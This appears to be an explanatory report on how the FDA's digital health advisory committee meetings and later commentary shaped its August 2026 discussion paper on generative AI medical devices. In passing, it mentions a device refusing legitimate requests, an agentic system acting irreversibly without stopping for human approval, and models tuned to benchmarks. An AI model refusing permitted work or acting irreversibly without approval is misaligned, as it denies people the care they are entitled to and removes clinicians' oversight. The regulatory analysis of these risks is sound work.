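Before the committee began its own discussion, FDA scientist Aldo Badano told members how researchers were testing generative models. His example was a device that reads a medical image and writes a radiology report, which testers might compare with a clinician's report. He described three methods:

- Benchmarking runs a model on an outside set of test data, with the metrics fixed in advance. It lets testers compare many models on equal terms, but developers may tune a model to the test and make it worse on data from a different clinic.
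- Expert evaluation relies on clinicians to judge the output. They can catch an error that barely changes the text, such as "fusion" for "effusion" or left for right. Their time is expensive, however, and their judgments vary.
- Model-based evaluation uses one model to check another under human oversight. It can handle large volumes, but the results are unreliable if the two models are too alike.

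FDA laboratories were already studying a model that checks generated radiology findings through a series of yes-or-no questions. Badano also listed foundation models that the device manufacturer does not control as a regulatory problem, and said some of the evidence for a generative device might be gathered after its sale. The committee heard these ideas from the FDA before it gave any advice.

### Statements in 2025

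In January 2025 the FDA asked whether its draft guidance suited generative AI. That autumn it requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices, including generative ones, once they are in use, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Stakeholder Feedback on AI-Enabled Medical Device Performance*. Manufacturers mostly test such devices on past data or fixed benchmarks. The FDA said these tests provide a baseline but cannot be expected to predict how devices will behave as clinical conditions change, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*.

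The committee had asked for similar monitoring a year earlier, but the FDA had put monitoring on that meeting's agenda. The industry trade group AdvaMed replied that existing quality rules already provided for surveillance and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported.

### The committee's second meeting

On 6 November 2025 the committee met online to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had by then authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but no generative device for a mental health condition, according to the agency's official summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025).

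The FDA's questions began with a hypothetical prescription app, based on a large language model, for adults with major depression who are not in therapy. The agency asked about the app's benefits and risks, monitoring, labeling, and the evidence it would need before sale. It then asked members about versions sold without a prescription, including one that diagnosed depression by itself and one that diagnosed and treated several conditions. Finally, it asked whether their answers about the prescription app would change for patients aged 21 or under.

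Members thought the prescription app could widen access to care and shorten waits, but they worried that it would miss signs of danger or give unsafe advice. They wanted trials to use a more demanding comparison than a waiting list, to measure patients' daily functioning as well as their symptoms, and to count the safety problems the app fails to detect. They also thought testing should start under clinicians' oversight and proceed in steps, and that the manufacturer should monitor for drift and excessive use once the app is on the market.

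The committee wanted stricter requirements for versions of the app that acted more independently. For people with an existing diagnosis, members would consider nonprescription use only in mild cases. They did not believe current AI could reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal patients, so an app that diagnosed depression by itself would need extensive randomized trials and close agreement with clinicians. The version for several conditions seemed even riskier to them. For children and adolescents, members wanted large pediatric trials and continuous oversight by clinicians, and they were strongly uncomfortable with any autonomous use.

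Two guest speakers made proposals that resemble parts of the later discussion paper. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, suggested modeling chatbot oversight on how clinicians gain and keep their credentials, with reviews of transcripts or simulated sessions. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily proposed levels of autonomy modeled on the six levels used for self-driving cars. Thomas Maddox, a committee member, had asked earlier how quality assurance for AI might mirror the way human therapists maintain standards.

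The official summary ends with thanks to the participants. It announces no guidance, deadline or other follow-up.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

The FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026. The accompanying web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper "does not represent draft or final guidance". The paper proposes no policy changes, does not specify what evidence manufacturers should submit, and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas it discusses. The disclaimer closely resembles the one in the FDA's background paper for the 2024 meeting.

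The 2026 discussion paper responds to a problem with testing. Manufacturers usually test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for this to work, according to passages quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

#### The risk framework

The FDA proposes judging each function of a device by its independence and by the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. The software may offer information, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision or act alone.

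Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples. Advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only supplies information in both cases. Software that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

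Manufacturers could not lower a device's risk just by adding a disclaimer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an instruction less directive. A conversation can also begin with general information and drift into instructions. When software decides whether a patient needs more urgent care, the FDA is concerned both about missing patients who need it and about needless referrals, which burden hospitals and erode trust.

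Manufacturers cannot yet use the framework to determine what the FDA requires for their devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not matched positions on the grid to Classes I, II and III or to specific amounts of evidence.

#### Testing devices like clinicians

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to evaluating devices before sale, loosely modeled on how clinicians qualify. Examiners test a doctor's core skills and then confirm them in practice, rather than testing every case the doctor might meet. A manufacturer would do something similar with the finished device, since testing the foundation model alone would not be enough.

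The manufacturer would first benchmark the device outside patient care. The paper lists ten areas to choose from, depending on the device's use and risk. They include recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended task, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question. Refusing legitimate requests would also count against a device.

Good benchmark results may not carry over to a clinic, so the manufacturer would then confirm them under realistic conditions. It could run the device on past patient data, or use "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside a real clinic without its output affecting care. Other options are trained actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study, which the FDA says not every device would need.

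Many questions put to a generative device have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device's output with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with the performance of a "median clinician in practice". The choice of comparison can change the result, because a device could do as well as the median clinician and still do worse than the panel.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the approach is as new as its terminology. She considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially the same as the verification and validation that manufacturers already do. She also objects that the FDA does not explain how to write the design requirements that a manufacturer would use to set its pass marks, a step that arguably should come first.

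#### More reliance on monitoring

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if monitoring after sale is stronger. A manufacturer might periodically repeat the benchmarks, look for drift and have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs. The agency also asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of this work, while recognizing that someone would have to evaluate them too.

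Reviewing conversations after a device is sold can catch rare errors that earlier testing missed, but patients may encounter those errors first. Suppose a device makes a dangerous error in one conversation in 1,000. A test of 500 conversations before sale would have about a 61% chance of missing the error. If patients then had 100,000 conversations with the device and clinicians reviewed a random 2%, the clinicians would have about an 86% chance of seeing at least one such error, but about 100 conversations would already have contained it.

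After changing the model or its instructions, the manufacturer could also repeat the tests it ran before the sale and compare the scores. Change control plans might cover some of these updates, but Hall Render sees a tension because generative systems can change in ways that are hard to list in advance. The foundation model's developer may also change the model without involving the device manufacturer.

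#### Foundation models and agents

To get information about foundation models, the FDA suggests voluntary "device master files". A developer would send the agency confidential details about its model, such as training data sources, known failures and results for different groups of patients. With the developer's permission, a device manufacturer could refer to the file in its marketing submission without seeing the contents. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule maker that wants to keep its recipe secret, although the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug inside.

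A master file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device manufacturer would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. The plan depends on developers choosing to take part. The FDA acknowledges their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful.

The paper deals separately with agentic systems, which can plan and carry out several steps and use outside tools. Many of their uses, such as paperwork, may fall outside the FDA's authority. For systems that count as devices, the FDA asks whether greater autonomy and fewer chances for human review call for extra safeguards. One suggested benchmark checks whether a system stops for human approval before doing something irreversible.

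### Applying the four tests

The FDA published the discussion paper almost 21 months after the first meeting and more than nine months after the second, so staff had time to use both the committee's advice and the written comments.

The FDA also appears to have acknowledged the first meeting. Innolitics reports that the discussion paper cites the November 2024 meeting as its origin, and Eglovitch dates the FDA's work on a framework to that meeting. There is less evidence that the FDA acknowledged the second meeting. Covington includes it in the paper's background but does not say the paper cites it. Neither the FDA's web page nor its press release names the committee.

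Innolitics has a stake in the matter: it sells regulatory services, and its post's author spoke at the 2024 meeting's public hearing, where he proposed lighter requirements before sale in exchange for nightly automated checks afterward. He now sees his own positions in the paper. His report that the paper cites the meeting is still fairly credible, since anyone can check it against a public document. But a citation of the meeting doesn't credit the committee any more than it credits him, Badano or any other speaker.

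#### Benchmarking

All three of Badano's methods appear in the discussion paper. It names benchmarking, includes clinicians' review of real cases, which is a form of expert evaluation, and allows for AI models as graders and supervisors. The committee's requests for stress tests and repeatability checks fit the proposed benchmarks and may have helped fill in the list, but the FDA's scientists had the basic method before the committee made these requests.

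The comparison with clinicians' training appears to come from journal articles rather than the committee's 2024 advice on premarket evaluation, which covered metrics, data and device descriptions but not credentials. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites three articles for the idea, one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 and two from 2026 in *JAMA* and *JAMA Health Forum*. FDA staff could also have picked it up from Areán or from Maddox's question in November 2025, but neither was a committee recommendation.

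#### Foundation models

The case for crediting the committee is stronger for the master files. In 2024, members pointed out that device manufacturers often cannot obtain the information the committee wanted about foundation models. A confidential file sent directly to the FDA addresses that problem.

But Badano had raised the problem before the committee discussed it, and the master file program already existed. Innolitics also says that in 2024, according to FDA minutes from one of Innolitics's consultations, the agency suggested using the program for a model inside another company's device. Innolitics doesn't give the month, so the suggestion may have come before or after the committee met. The committee may have persuaded the FDA that the problem needed a general solution, but it doesn't seem to have invented this one.

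#### Monitoring

The committee recommended checking for drift and using automated audits, and the FDA's options include drift monitoring and AI supervisors. The FDA's more consequential proposal is to accept greater uncertainty before sale, which the committee did not recommend. In 2024 members wanted submissions to include a monitoring plan, but did not offer it as a substitute for other evidence. In 2025 they asked for demanding trials as well as strong surveillance.

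Lenz points out that the FDA had considered such a trade-off before, in an older guidance on weighing benefits and risks. The agency said it might authorize a device despite remaining questions about effectiveness if data would be collected after the device went on sale. In her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to do this. Badano had also told the committee that the evidence for generative AI devices might include some collected after they go on sale.

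The limited first deployment that Steven Posnack proposed in 2024 would have been a more distinctive sign of the committee's influence. Shadow deployment is only slightly similar, because the device's output is not used in patient care.

#### Risk

The grid fits the committee's November 2025 request for a "risk-tiered regulatory framework." However, the FDA's questions for that meeting had described a series of increasingly independent devices, so members were responding to a scale the agency had already outlined. Lenz also compares the grid to ISO 14971, an international standard that rates the probability and severity of harm. The parallel is imperfect, because human supervision affects how many errors reach patients but not how many the software makes. Covington finds a similar matrix in an FDA draft guidance on AI used to support decisions about drugs.

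### Other influences on the paper

Covington writes that the discussion paper "follows" the committee's two meetings. The paper did come after them, but it also came after a change of administration, a request for comment and several journal articles, and the order of events cannot show which of these influenced it. Internal drafts might show a meeting's influence if an idea was missing before the meeting and present soon afterwards.

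There is also reason to think the FDA would have published something similar without the committee, because it had started its work on change control plans the same way, with a discussion paper in 2019, before the committee existed.

In its press release, the FDA ties the paper to "one of the Trump Administration's key priorities", using AI to bring medical products to market faster. Accepting more uncertainty before sale would serve that aim, but it would also be consistent with the older benefit-risk guidance. It is therefore unclear from the proposal alone how much the administration's priorities contributed.

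The FDA had also learned from its own reviews. Innolitics reports that on 23 December 2025 the agency gave 510(k) clearance to UpDoc, a product with a narrow language-model function supervised by clinicians. In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) finds some of that guidance's concepts in the discussion paper, such as whether a user knows enough to judge an output independently.

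### Comments and the FDA's response

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, which describes competing views on how to regulate generative AI. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies all took part.

Responsibility was one point of contention. Provider groups wanted technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of their devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The committee had favored shared responsibility in 2024, and the FDA had asked in the discussion paper how to divide monitoring work.

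Business groups were more concerned with how strict the rules would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis approach but asks the FDA to refine it. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

US and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a Boston conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. By early December the FDA had apparently published neither a formal reply to the comments nor draft guidance on generative AI devices. Covington had warned in August that formal policy might take months or years.
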